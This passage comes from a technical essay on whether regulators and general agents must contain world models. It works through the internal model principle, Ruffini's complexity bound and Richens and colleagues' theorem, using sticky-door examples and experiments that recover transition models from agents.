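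The rock and the clocks are weaker counterexamples to the original linear result. In the room with the sunlight, the error rises to 1 when the controller is switched off, and the integrator's value produces the cancelling signal. The controller therefore uses its copy of the disturbance, unlike the rock.

### Is this a model in the Bayesian sense?

Cognitive scientists often describe the brain's internal model as a set of beliefs that it updates on evidence by Bayes' rule. Baltieri and colleagues ask whether the control engineers' model is the same kind of model. They define a model as a simplified system that changes state in step with the original and may merge several of the original's states into one. For example, if a disturbance cycles through 1, 2, 3 and 4, a controller that alternates between A and B can model it, with A standing for "1 or 3" and B for "2 or 4".

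They prove that anyone can interpret such a controller as a Bayesian reasoner whose beliefs are sets of possibilities without numerical probabilities. In state A, it believes the disturbance is at 1 or 3, and at the next step it believes the disturbance is at 2 or 4. But this reasoning is very limited, because observations never change what the controller believes. Even an observation that the disturbance is at 1 would leave the next belief at "2 or 4", since the interpretation allows the disturbance to move from 1 to either.

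Wentworth's theorem requires a regulator to retain the information in its data about the state, but not to predict how the state will change. The principle, by contrast, requires Wonham's controller to reproduce how the disturbance changes, though only while the controller receives no new information. Harwood suggests looking for a theorem that combines the two.

### Does a thermostat contain a model?

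In one online discussion of Conant and Ashby's theorem, a critic said that a room thermostat obviously contains no model. It compares the temperature with the setting on its dial and turns a switch on or off. The engineers who designed it knew what heaters do, but nobody could find that knowledge in the device. Someone replied that the engineers did the modelling in advance and built the results into the thermostat. It turns the heater on when the room is cold, which is the right response only because heaters warm rooms.

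Both descriptions of the device are accurate. The wiring reflects one fact about the world, the direction of the heater's effect, since the same thermostat connected to an air conditioner would make a cold room colder. But that fact contains much less information than a transition function, and the thermostat can't use it to predict tomorrow's temperature.

The internal model principle gives a more definite answer, which depends on the type of thermostat. Ruffini (2025) notes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that a simple on/off thermostat makes the temperature cycle around its target and never settle there. It has no integrator, so it lacks the internal model that exact regulation would require. A thermostat with integral control can hold the temperature exactly at the target against a constant disturbance, and it contains a model in the principle's sense. The critic in the online discussion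 listed PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, the standard industrial type, as examples of controllers without models, but Wonham uses their integrator as a familiar example of an internal model.

### Program length in place of entropy

Ruffini counts even the on/off thermostat as having a model, because he defines a model by shared information. He aims for a theorem that requires neither linear equations nor perfect regulation. He uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, in place of entropy. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string. A very short program can print a million zeros, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself can print the results of a million coin tosses.

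Ruffini treats the world, W, and the regulator, R, as deterministic programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps and produce a record of the outcome. He compares the complexity of this record with the regulator switched on and switched off. The difference is the gap:

Δ = K(record with regulator off) − K(record with regulator on)

The regulator is good if Δ is positive. It contains a model of the world if the two programs share information, in the sense that describing them together takes fewer bits than describing them separately:

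I(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R)

His main theorem concerns the probability that a particular world and regulator produced the record. He gives shorter programs a higher prior probability, halving it for each extra bit. For some constant C, he then proves

P(W,R | record) ≤ C × 2^(I(W:R) − Δ)

The proof goes as follows:

1. Given the record with the regulator on, the probability of a particular pair is roughly 2 to the power K(record with regulator on) − K(W,R), because longer explanations are less likely.
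2. By the definition of shared information, K(W,R) equals K(W) + K(R) − I(W:R).
3. The world program can produce the "off" record without help from the regulator, so K(W) must be at least about as large as the complexity of that record.
4. Substituting these into the first step gives an exponent of at most I(W:R) − Δ − K(R), plus a constant. Ruffini then drops K(R), which can only make the bound looser.

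Suppose the record takes 1,000 bits with the regulator off and 100 bits with it on, a gap of 900 bits. A pair that shares only 880 bits then has a probability of at most C × 2^−20, or about C divided by a million. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Ruffini suggests estimating the gap with an ordinary file compressor.

Ruffini acknowledges that a simple record proves little on its own, since a simple world and a simple regulator could produce it without sharing any information. He thinks the comparison with the "off" record solves this problem, and concludes that a large gap between the two records makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator shares little information with the world.

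That conclusion doesn't follow from the bound, as the room with the blackout blind shows. Suppose the weather over 1,000 days is as patternless as a series of coin tosses. The world program is deterministic, so it must contain the whole sequence. With the blind open, the record of light and dim days takes about 1,000 bits. A regulator that always closes the blind reduces the record to "dark" repeated 1,000 times, which takes only a few bits once the number of days is fixed. The gap is nearly 1,000 bits, but the regulator's program is tiny and can't share more information with the world than it contains.

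Ruffini's bound gives this pair a probability of at most about C × 2^−1000 because any particular 1,000-day sequence of weather is that improbable. There are about 2^1000 such sequences, and the bound limits each one separately, so it doesn't show that they are improbable together. Giving the regulator a copy of the weather wouldn't help either. That would add about 1,000 bits of shared information, but also about 1,000 bits to K(R), the term Ruffini drops. The two would cancel out, so the regulator that ignores the weather explains the dark room at least as well as one that has memorised it.

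## How can an agent's choices reveal how its environment works?

A regulator that always closes the blackout blind can ignore the weather because it has one task, and one response always achieves it. *General agents need world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues (the conference version of *General agents contain world models*), rules out such shortcuts by requiring the agent to do well on a very large set of goals. Some of those goals amount to bets on how often an event will happen. An agent that bets well must act as though it knows the odds, so someone who sets the bets can work out the odds from its choices, without observing the environment.

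### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the environment, like the sticky door, has a finite number of states, fixed probabilities, and a route from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the state, has at least two actions, and follows a goal-conditioned policy that never randomises.

Richens and colleagues write goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. A basic goal consists of a set of target states or actions and one of three times: *now*, *next* (one step later) or *eventually*. For example, the robot might have to push now, have the door open next, or reach its charger eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of basic goals to achieve in order. It can also be a set of alternative sequences, and its depth is then the length of the longest one.

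The sequences allow no second tries. Suppose the goal is to eventually push the closed door and have it open next. If the door stays closed the first time the robot pushes it, the robot has failed. Without this rule, the robot could keep pushing until the door opened. It would then succeed with certainty whether pushes worked 30% of the time or 3%, so we could not infer that probability from its success.

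The agent must have a failure rate of at most δ on every goal up to some depth N. If it does, the theorem guarantees that someone can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P from the policy alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)) )

This holds for any δ below 1. The bound shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often, and as P moves from one half toward 0 or 1.

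### A bet on the door

To estimate the chance that a push opens the closed door, choose a number of attempts, n, and a threshold, k. Then give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Push now, and then have the door open on at most k of n attempts.
- Pull now, and then have the door open on more than k of n attempts.

An attempt is a push of the closed door. The robot's first action is only a signal, and in Nayebi's version of the goal it doesn't count as an attempt. A robot that starts with a push can succeed only if the door opens k times or fewer, while one that starts with a pull can succeed only if it opens more than k times. The first action therefore commits the robot to one of these outcomes, and a robot that never randomises can't split its choice between them.

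Nothing the robot does later can improve its odds. It has to make all n attempts, and each one opens the door with the same probability, p. After a successful push, it pulls the door closed and tries again. In a larger environment the agent might need a long journey to get back to the right state, but it can always get there, and "eventually" sets no deadline. The number of successes, X, therefore has a *binomial* distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p:

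P(X = r) = [n! / (r!(n − r)!)] × pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ

To show that no policy can do better than these odds, the proof adds an imaginary action that instantly returns the agent to the state where it makes its attempts. An extra option can't reduce the agent's best chance of success, and even with this one, that chance is still the binomial probability. Without the imaginary action, the agent can achieve the same probability by taking a longer route back. Cifuentes notes that these goals require reasoning only at the first step.

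Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one to push the closed door eventually and one for the result at the next step. The opening action adds another, so n attempts make a goal of depth 2n + 1, and 50 attempts need a depth of 101. The language has no symbol for "at most k times", so the full goal must list all 2⁵⁰ possible sequences of success and failure, about a thousand trillion. Cifuentes later showed that goals with only two sequences each are enough to recover the probabilities.

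### From the switch to the probability

We then repeat the question with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to n. At k = n, "more than k" is impossible, so the robot must bet on "at most k" if it hasn't already. We call the lowest threshold at which it makes that bet k*.

A perfect agent always takes the likelier side, so its k* is the median of the binomial distribution, the smallest k for which the chance of k or fewer successes is at least one half. The median is within 1 of the average, np, so k*/n is within 1/n of p.

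An imperfect agent can sometimes take the less likely side, but only when the two sides are close. If the side it takes has less than (1 − δ) times the chance of the other, it will exceed its failure rate however well it plays afterwards. The proof turns this into a bound in four steps:

1. At k*, the agent bets on "at most k*", so P(X ≤ k*) is at least (1 − δ) times P(X > k*). These two chances add up to 1, so P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).
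2. At k* − 1, the agent still bet on "more than k* − 1", which is the same as "at least k*". By the same reasoning, P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). If k* is 0, this is true automatically.
3. These two facts keep k* out of the far tails of the distribution. By the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that X is t or more standard deviations above its average is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same limit applies below the average. If k* is t standard deviations from the average, then 1/(1 + t²) must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which simplifies to t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ).
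4. The standard deviation of X is √(np(1 − p)), so k* is within √(np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)) of np. Dividing by n gives the error in the estimate k*/n, and replacing n with (N − 1)/2 gives the theorem's formula.

Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function. The door has eight such combinations. The questioner can use binary search to find a switch among 51 thresholds with about six questions.

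The questioner must know that the agent is competent, because an overconfident robot will also switch choices at some point, and the estimate will then reflect the robot's mistake.

### Fifty attempts at the sticky door

Each push opens the door with probability 0.3, so 50 pushes open it 15 times on average. The table shows the chances for counts near 15 and which bets an agent could choose at each of two failure rates.

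| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Bets allowed if δ = 0.1 | Bets allowed if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.328 | 0.672 | More than 13 | More than 13 |
| 14 | 0.447 | 0.553 | More than 14 | Either |
| 15 | 0.569 | 0.431 | At most 15 | Either |
| 16 | 0.684 | 0.316 | At most 16 | At most 16 |

With δ = 0.1, the robot can take the less likely side only if that side has at least 90% of the other's chance. The less likely side has 81% of the other's chance at k = 14 and 76% at k = 15, so the robot must switch at k = 15, and the estimate is 15/50, or 0.3. With δ = 0.5, the less likely side needs at least half the other's chance, so the robot could switch at 14, 15 or 16. The estimate is then 0.28, 0.30 or 0.32.

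Someone who doesn't know p has to infer it from the robot's bets. If a robot with δ = 0.1 switches at 15, its bets at 14 and 15 are consistent with any p between about 0.287 and 0.316.

The theorem's general bound is much looser than this. With δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, it is √(0.42/90), or about 0.068, which would allow a switch anywhere from 12 to 18. With δ = 0.5 it is about 0.092. The bound is loose because it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for distributions of every shape and so ignores the specific shape of the binomial. A second version of the bound, for small δ and many attempts, approximates the binomial with a bell curve. One part of its error shrinks in proportion to δ/√n and the rest in proportion to 1/n. For the door with δ = 0.1, the part due to δ is about 0.004, much smaller than the gap of 0.02 between neighbouring estimates.

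*World Models in Pieces* gets a tighter bound from a different bet, in which the agent chooses between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. A perfect agent prefers the lower number when p is below (r + 1)/(n + 1) and the higher number when p is above it. The resulting bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

This requires δ to be below one half. In an experiment with n = 100, the new bound was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% for the 2025 bound. For 50 attempts at the sticky door and δ = 0.1, the new formula gives about 0.039.

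The original bets can reveal more than the new ones, even though the new bound is tighter. Near the average, neighbouring numbers of successes are almost equally likely, so an imperfect agent has more freedom to choose between them. With δ = 0.1, a robot could switch at r = 14, 15 or 16 under the new bets, but at only one value of r under the original bets. The 2025 bound understates how informative the original bets are, mainly because of how the proof estimates the tails.

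### Events too rare for the bets

Suppose the door's latch also jams on one push in a thousand, and a pull frees it. The questioner can ask the robot to bet on jams instead of openings. The chance of no jams in 50 pushes is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.951, so the chance of at least one is about 0.049. At k = 0, any robot with a failure rate below 0.94 must bet on no jams. So k* and the estimated chance of a jam are both 0.

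The robot would have to make the same bets if the latch never jammed. With δ = 0.1, it would also have to make them if the latch jammed on one push in a hundred, so we can't tell from the bets which of these three latches the robot has.

This is consistent with the theorem, because the error is 0.001 and the bound for this case is about 0.005. But the bound is larger than the probability being estimated. An error of 0.001 hardly matters for predicting a single push. If the robot pushes the door 1,000 times a day, however, the latch has a 63% chance of jamming at least once each day, while in the recovered model that chance is zero. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents to verify the agents' plans. A plan whose only danger is a rare event could pass a check against a model recovered this way.

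Deeper goals can reveal the jam. A perfect agent starts betting on at least one jam at 693 attempts, when the chance of at least one passes 50%, and this requires a goal of depth 1,387. With δ = 0.1, the agent can keep betting against a jam until 747 attempts. If the event had a chance of one in a million, even a perfect agent would start betting on it only at about 693,000 attempts.

The method recovers certain and impossible transitions exactly, at any depth that allows at least one attempt. Pulling the open door always closes it, so 50 pulls will close it 50 times. For every k below 50, "more than k" is certain and "at most k" is impossible. Any agent with δ below 1 must therefore bet on "more than k" until k reaches 50, and the estimate is 50/50, or 1. If a transition is impossible, the agent bets on "at most 0" at the first choice, and the estimate is 0. This matches the formula, because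 P(1 − P) is zero in both cases. But an estimate of 0 can also occur when the transition is merely rare.

The problem with rare events comes from the bets used in the proof, since the theorem assumes competence on *every* goal up to the given depth, including goals that set one kind of event against another. For example, the robot might have to choose between trying to jam the latch on the next push and trying to open the door on all of the next six attempts. The chance of the jam is 0.001 and the chance of six openings is 0.3⁶, or about 0.0007, so a robot with δ = 0.1 must choose the jam. If the alternative is only five openings, which have a chance of about 0.0024, it must choose the openings. Someone who already knew that pushes open the door 30% of the time could conclude from these two choices that the chance of a jam is between about 0.0007 and 0.0027. These goals have a depth of at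 most 13, so the assumption of competence can reveal much more about rare events than the proof shows.

### Planning, inverse reinforcement learning and the third problem

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two familiar problems that involve an environment, a goal and a policy. *Planning* means working out a policy from the environment and the goal. For example, if pushes sometimes open the door and the goal is to open it, a planner will find that the robot should push. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring the goal from the environment and the policy. Someone who knows how the door works and sees the robot pushing might infer that it is trying to open the door. The 2025 theorem covers the remaining case, inferring the environment from the goals and the policy.

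Both inverse problems usually need more than one observation. A robot that pushes a closed door might be rewarded for opening it or just for pushing, and watching the robot in other environments could help settle which. Similarly, one bet on the sticky door gives only an upper or a lower limit on p, so the questioner needs bets at several thresholds to narrow it down. A planner can then use the recovered environment to find policies for goals that nobody has given the agent.

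In *General agents need world models*, Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to artificial general intelligence. Systems such as PaLM-E and RT-2, which control robots, are already highly competent without an explicit model. But if such a system met the theorem's standard, its policy would determine an approximate transition function, so model-free training would not have avoided the need to learn how the environment works. Richens and colleagues therefore recommend putting effort into learning good world models. They also infer that an agent can't meet the standard in an environment whose workings are too hard to learn.

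That slogan is much broader than what the proof shows. A household robot could do every chore it was given, even those with hundreds of steps, and still have no idea whether the door will open more than 14 times in 50 attempts. If it always bet on "more than k", even when k was 50, which is impossible in 50 attempts, it would be certain to fail a goal that a competent agent would be certain to achieve. That one failure would make its failure rate over the full set of goals 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about what it contains. Whether the conclusion applies to the robot depends on whether being good at chores also requires being good at bets like these.

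## How many kinds of goal must the agent be good at?

A robot that only does chores pursues far fewer kinds of goal than the 2025 theorem requires. The information it needs about its environment depends on those goals. If they are narrow enough, the robot can be perfect at all of them without revealing a definite value for any of the environment's probabilities.

### Goals settled at the next step

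A *myopic* agent is competent only at goals settled by its next step. Each such goal has a set of target states, and the agent succeeds if the next state is one of them. To be optimal, the agent needs only a list that gives the best action for each starting state and each set of targets. Richens and colleagues prove that this list puts no useful bound on any transition probability.

The proof uses an environment in which actions make no difference. Suppose pushing and pulling a closed door both open it with probability p, and both have the same effect on an open door. Every action is then equally good for every goal, so any list of choices is optimal. Whatever the robot chooses, its choices are therefore consistent with an environment like this, with p anywhere from just above 0 to 1.

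The robot's choices still reveal which action is likelier to work. If it pushes a closed door when asked to have the door open at the next step, a push must be at least as likely as a pull to open it. But this only ranks the two probabilities, without giving their values. At the sticky door, a push works 30% of the time and a pull never does. The robot would make the same choices if a push worked 90% of the time and a pull 89%, so the theorem doesn't depend on exact ties. Adding states doesn't help. With 20 states there are about a million possible sets of targets, but the agent's choices for all of them would still only rank actions against one another.

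These goals lack a scale, which Nayebi supplies by letting the agent choose between betting on an event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose the robot can either bet that its next push will open the door or take a lottery ticket, and it makes this choice for each of ten tickets, with chances of winning of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. If a perfect robot prefers the bet to the three worst tickets but prefers the other seven tickets to the bet, the probability that the push will open the door must be between 0.25 and 0.35.

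The robot never has to look more than one step ahead to make these choices. Depth matters in the 2025 theorem because its goals contain no lotteries. The agent instead compares different numbers of successes in 50 attempts, and these counts provide the scale that lotteries would otherwise provide.

### One fixed reward

Most reinforcement learning agents maximise a single reward over many steps. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, by Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Alex Altair, measures how much information such an agent's policy carries about its environment. The paper assumes that the reward depends only on the state and that at least two states have different rewards. It also assumes that the agent sees the state and always takes the same action in a given state. If there are n states and m actions, an optimal policy carries exactly n log₂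 m bits.

The proof has four steps:

1. There are mⁿ possible policies, because the agent chooses one of m actions in each of n states.
2. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where a different policy is. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of all possible environments.
3. Two policies almost never tie for best in an environment chosen at random.
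4. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/mⁿ of the original range. That is worth log₂(mⁿ) bits, or n log₂ m.

With 20 states and 5 actions, the size of the environment in Richens and colleagues' experiments, this comes to about 46 bits. The transition function has 1,900 free parameters, 19 for each of the 100 state-action pairs, since the 20 probabilities for each pair must add up to 1. The policy therefore carries about one bit for every 41 parameters, and each parameter is a real number that would take infinitely many bits to specify exactly.

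With the sticky door, the policy's two bits show only which action is better in each state. If the robot earns a point for each step the door is open, for example, pushing is better in both states. A myopic agent's choices show the same two comparisons, which don't bound any probability.

The comparisons count as information because Harwood and colleagues start with a *uniform prior*, which treats all possible transition functions as equally likely. Under this prior, a push and a pull each have an expected chance of 1/2 of opening the closed door. Learning that a push is better raises its expected chance to 2/3 and lowers the pull's to 1/3. The true values are 0.3 for the push and 0 for the pull, so the estimate for the push has become worse. Knowing the policy improves such estimates on average across all possible environments, but not necessarily in every one.

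The result also holds for any other prior that stays the same when the actions are relabeled. For priors that do change, n log₂ m is an upper limit, since a person who already suspects that pushing opens doors learns less from seeing a robot push. The uniform prior is unrealistic because it gives zero probability to environments like the sticky door, where six of the eight transition probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, and to environments with states where the action makes no difference. A robot riding in a lift may be in such a state, and its action there reveals nothing. For a real environment with 20 states and 5 actions, 46 bits is therefore better read as a maximum.

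Even if an agent were optimal for every possible reward on these two states, its policies wouldn't reveal the 0.3. Every reward favours either the open door or the closed one, so the best policy always depends on the same two comparisons.

### How few test goals are enough?

Richens and colleagues state their main theorem for all goals up to a given depth, and there are enormously many of these. At the sticky door there are 48 basic goals, since each of the 16 sets of state-action pairs can go with *now*, *next* or *eventually*. There are therefore 48¹⁰¹ sequences of 101 basic goals, and any collection of these sequences also counts as a goal.

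The proof uses almost none of the goals the agent is assumed to be good at. With 50 attempts, it needs 51 thresholds for each of the door's eight transitions, or 408 goals. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, it needs about 100,000 goals. The agent could fail at every other goal, including all its chores, and its policy would still determine the transition function.

Each of these goals is very long, though, because the count of successes can come about in so many ways. Cifuentes proves that goals with only two alternatives are enough. For the sticky door, the robot would choose between these:

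- Push now, and then have the door open on every one of r attempts.
- Pull now, and then have the door stay closed on every one of s attempts.

If each push opens the door with probability p, the best achievable chances are pʳ and (1 − p)ˢ. A perfect robot chooses the openings when pʳ is larger. Taking logarithms, this happens when

r/s < log(1 − p) / log p

The right-hand side increases with p, so its value determines p. To find that value, the questioner can fix s at 50 and raise r until the robot switches. At the sticky door the right-hand side is about 0.296. The robot will try for 14 openings rather than 50 failures, but it won't try for 15, so the value is between 14/50 and 15/50. This puts p between about 0.292 and 0.302. If p is above one half, the questioner swaps the roles of opening and staying closed.

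With n attempts, this method finds the value on the right to within 1/n. Converting it to a probability multiplies the error by at most 2 log(n + 1), so the error in p is of order log n / n. For a perfect agent, the original bets give a slightly smaller error, of order 1/n. Cifuentes's method does better when the agent is imperfect. Its error is still of order log n / n if the failure rate is below one half, although the agent must handle goals about three times as deep. For an imperfect agent, the bound in the 2025 theorem shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

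Richens and colleagues had already used goals of this form in their experiments, because they are simpler to implement. But the robot almost always fails at them. Its chance of 14 openings in a row is about 5 in 100 million, and its chance of 50 failures in a row is about 2 in 100 million. In the original bets, the better side always has at least an even chance.

A robot that chose the 50 failures over the 14 openings would have a failure rate of 62% on that goal, but it would succeed only about three fewer times in every 100 million tries. Training that rewarded the robot only for success would be very unlikely to correct this mistake.

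Goals of this form are also worse at revealing rare events. Suppose a push jams the latch one time in a thousand. A perfect robot will bet on a jam at the next attempt only if the alternative is a run of at least 6,905 attempts without one. The original bets need only 693 attempts to reveal the jam.

### Are the test goals just bets?

Harwood and colleagues call the test goals "unnatural" and say that succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling the transition probabilities. Cifuentes notes that the goals depend on nothing in the environment except the probability in question, so the agent only has to calculate which side is more likely. Nayebi calls them bets. If being good at bets on how often a push works is the same as knowing how often it works, the theorem assumes what it is supposed to prove.

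This objection is right about where the proof gets its information. The theorem does add a calculation of how precisely an imperfect agent's choices determine the probability. But nobody would be surprised to learn that a bookmaker who always sets good odds knows the odds. The proof doesn't show the surprising claim, which is that agents need world models to be good at ordinary tasks.

The best reply is that ordinary tasks can contain the same comparisons. Suppose a delivery robot can either push at the sticky door until it opens or take a detour. Pushing takes 3.3 steps on average, so to save time the robot should push if the detour takes four steps and take the detour if it takes three. A robot that gets both cases right has a policy that is correct only if p is between 1/4 and 1/3. The detour lengths put bounds on p, as the lottery tickets did, even though the robot was never offered a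 bet.

Cifuentes's two-alternative goals make this reply stronger, because choosing the likelier of two plans is a normal part of planning. For example, Richens and colleagues' maintenance robot can either repair a machine itself, which requires every step of the repair to work, or find an engineer. If it reliably picks the better plan for many different machines, we can infer a good deal from its choices about how likely the repair steps are to work. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of simple tasks would also be enough to prove their result, but leave finding them to future work.

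The reply works only as far as the tasks require close comparisons. If every detour takes at least ten steps, the delivery robot's choice to stay shows only that a push works at least one time in ten. Nayebi's point about distinctions that the tasks never test therefore applies both to which probabilities an agent must know and to how precisely it must know them. Wentworth's theorem about memory avoids the problem by assuming tasks varied enough to test every difference between posteriors.

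The number of goals matters less than which outcomes they make the agent compare. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, an agent's choices on about 100,000 well-chosen bets are enough to estimate every transition probability, while its choices on a million one-step goals don't determine any of them. A chore robot needs an accurate model of the outcomes its chores require it to compare closely, which may involve a small part of the house.

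### Models that preserve only values

An agent with narrow goals can plan perfectly with a model that is wrong about the environment. Suppose a robot's push can leave a door wide open, ajar or closed, and these results are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the robot. The true probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so a push is worth 0.3 on average. A model with probabilities of 0.3, 0 and 0.7 gives the same average, even though all three probabilities are wrong and it rules out the door being left ajar.

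Researchers call such a model *value equivalent*. It must give the right values for a particular set of policies and ways of valuing states, but its transition probabilities can be wrong. The error matters only when the goals change. If someone asks the robot to leave the door ajar for a cat, the model will wrongly predict that pushing can't work. A model that gives the right averages for both tasks must have the true probabilities, because the new task fixes the chance of "ajar" and the original task then fixes the other two. As the range of goals widens, fewer wrong models remain value equivalent.

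*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) uses this idea to interpret MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached state-of-the-art performance in chess, Go and Atari games by planning with a learned model. MuZero's training teaches the model to predict rewards and values, but doesn't require it to reproduce the next board position or screen.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's learned model is unreliable for evaluating policies not encountered in training, which limits how much MuZero can improve its play by planning. MuZero partly avoids this problem because its search favours moves that its existing policy already rates highly, and the model is more accurate for those moves. MuZero can therefore play a game extremely well with a model that is reliable mainly near its own style of play, but someone couldn't rely on that model to predict a very different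 player.

### Models that cover only relevant actions

A model can also be partial by covering only some actions. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the 2025 theorem for this case. The actions in the paper are whole routines, such as "pick up the orange block". A state and an action form an *affordance* if taking the action in that state has close to its intended result. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room.

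The theorem covers agents that are good at sequences of up to n steps using these affordances. Let ζ be the largest amount by which the agent's chance of success should fall short of the best achievable chance. The agent may exceed this limit on some goals, and q is the greatest probability that it does so on any given one. If the agent never randomises, its policy determines the transition probabilities for the affordances, with a typical error of

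φ = ½ √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)))

The probability that the error exceeds φ by ε or more is at most ρⁿᵋ/(1 − ρ), where ρ = 2√(q(1 − q)). For example, if n is 100, ζ is 0.1 and q is 0.01, the typical error is about 0.055, and the probability of an error above about 0.105 is at most 1 in 2,500.

The theorem guarantees nothing about pairings that aren't affordances, so the robot needn't know what happens when it grasps at a block across the room. It still has to be good at long sequences. The bound also assumes that failures on different goals are independent, but real failures are likely to cluster. For example, a robot that is wrong about how often its grip slips will probably misjudge many goals that involve picking things up.

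Khetarpal and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether partial models are useful, rather than necessary. They used a language model to predict the results of a simulated robot arm's actions, and a search program to find a way to move three blocks close together. When the search considered every action, it found no solution within its limit of four simulations. When the language model first listed the possible actions in each state, the search found a solution after an average of 2.75 simulations over four runs.

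The saving can be much larger in longer tasks. If a task requires one particular sequence of six actions, with 20 to choose from at each step, a random search needs 64 million tries on average. A partial model that narrows each choice to five actions reduces this to about 16,000. But if the partial model leaves out a required action, the search will never succeed. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore propose a corrected version that occasionally tries actions the partial model has ruled out.

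## How close to optimal must the agent be?

An agent can pursue the right range of goals and still make poor choices on some of them. The theorems use three standards for how many poor choices an agent may make.

*Exact optimality* requires the best possible choice on every goal. Conant and Ashby assume it, as does Wentworth. A *worst-case* standard limits the failure rate on each goal, so exceeding the limit on even one goal disqualifies the agent. Richens and colleagues use this standard in their main theorem. An *average-case* standard limits only the mean failure rate over a set of goals, so good results on some goals can make up for bad results on others.

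A robot that bets on more than 50 openings in 50 pushes has a worst-case failure rate of 1, so the 2025 theorem guarantees nothing about it. But if it gets the other 407 test bets for the sticky door right, its average failure rate is 1/408, or about 0.25%. It then switches bets at k = 15, as a perfect robot would, so the questioner would still recover the right probability.

Real agents will often fail completely at some goals, because deep goals magnify small errors. Suppose the robot acts as if a push opens the door 20% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. If it has to choose between 20 openings in a row and 100 failures in a row, it will choose the failures, which are about 100,000 times less likely than the openings. Its failure rate on that goal is almost exactly 1, even though its estimate is off by only 10 percentage points.

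### The 2025 experiment

Richens and colleagues tested whether they could recover a model from agents like this. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of random wandering, from 500 to 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. They then asked each agent to choose between runs of successes and runs of failures, at depths from 10 to 600, and calculated the transition function from its choices.

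At every training length and every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals. The recovered models still improved steadily with training, as these average errors show:

| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 200 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Richens and colleagues also measured how deep a goal each agent could handle with an average failure rate of 4%. As this depth rose with training, the average error of the model recovered from the agent fell roughly as one over the square root of the depth, the same rate as the worst-case bound. An agent that could handle goals four times as deep yielded a model with about half the error.

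Asking the same agent deeper questions helped much less. For agents trained for 10,000 steps, the error stopped falling at about 0.031. This limit probably reflects what the agents had learned. They had 20 times as much experience as those trained for 500 steps, and their final error was five times smaller. Random sampling error would shrink by a similar factor (√20, about 4.5).

These errors are hard to judge because it is unclear which transitions they average over. Richens and colleagues describe them as averages over every combination of state, action and next state. By that measure, a model that set every probability to zero would have an average error of only 0.05, because the 20 probabilities for each state and action add up to 1. The agents with 500 steps had an average error of 0.155, about three times as large, so the averages may cover only transitions that can happen. Those have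 an average probability of at least 0.2, which would make an error of 0.155 poor and an error of 0.031 fairly good.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether agents *need* models, because Richens and colleagues built these agents with one. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and used them to choose the better bet. The experiment therefore tests whether a questioner can recover an imperfect model from an agent's choices. The environment is also tiny, with fewer than the 32 possible states of five doors that can each be open or closed.

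### Imperfect agents trained without a model

In a later experiment, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (*Inverting the Bellman Equation*, 2026) trained model-free agents to move the fingertip of a simulated two-jointed arm to one of four positions. The agents learned *Q-values*, which estimate the total reward an agent will collect after taking a given action in a given state, with later rewards counting for less.

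These scores contain more information than the agent's choices alone. Suppose the robot at the sticky door earns a point for each step that ends with the door open, and each step of delay halves the value of a reward. If it always pushes, a step that ends with the door open is worth 2 points in total, and one that ends with it closed is worth about 0.46. If the robot's score for pushing the closed door is 0.92, we can calculate the chance that a push opens it:

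(0.92 − 0.46) / (2 − 0.46) ≈ 0.3

Letcher and colleagues' method looks for the transition function that best fits all of an agent's scores in this way. They prove that, with suitable goals, the scores don't have to be exact. In a finite environment without randomness, the method recovers every transition exactly if the errors in the scores are small enough. If the finite environment has randomness, the bound on the model's error grows in proportion to the error in the scores.

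The arm's Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. Perhaps the Q-values were more consistent with one another than accurate. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model. These policies were close to optimal even for goals unlike those in the original training, such as turning the joints at a particular speed.

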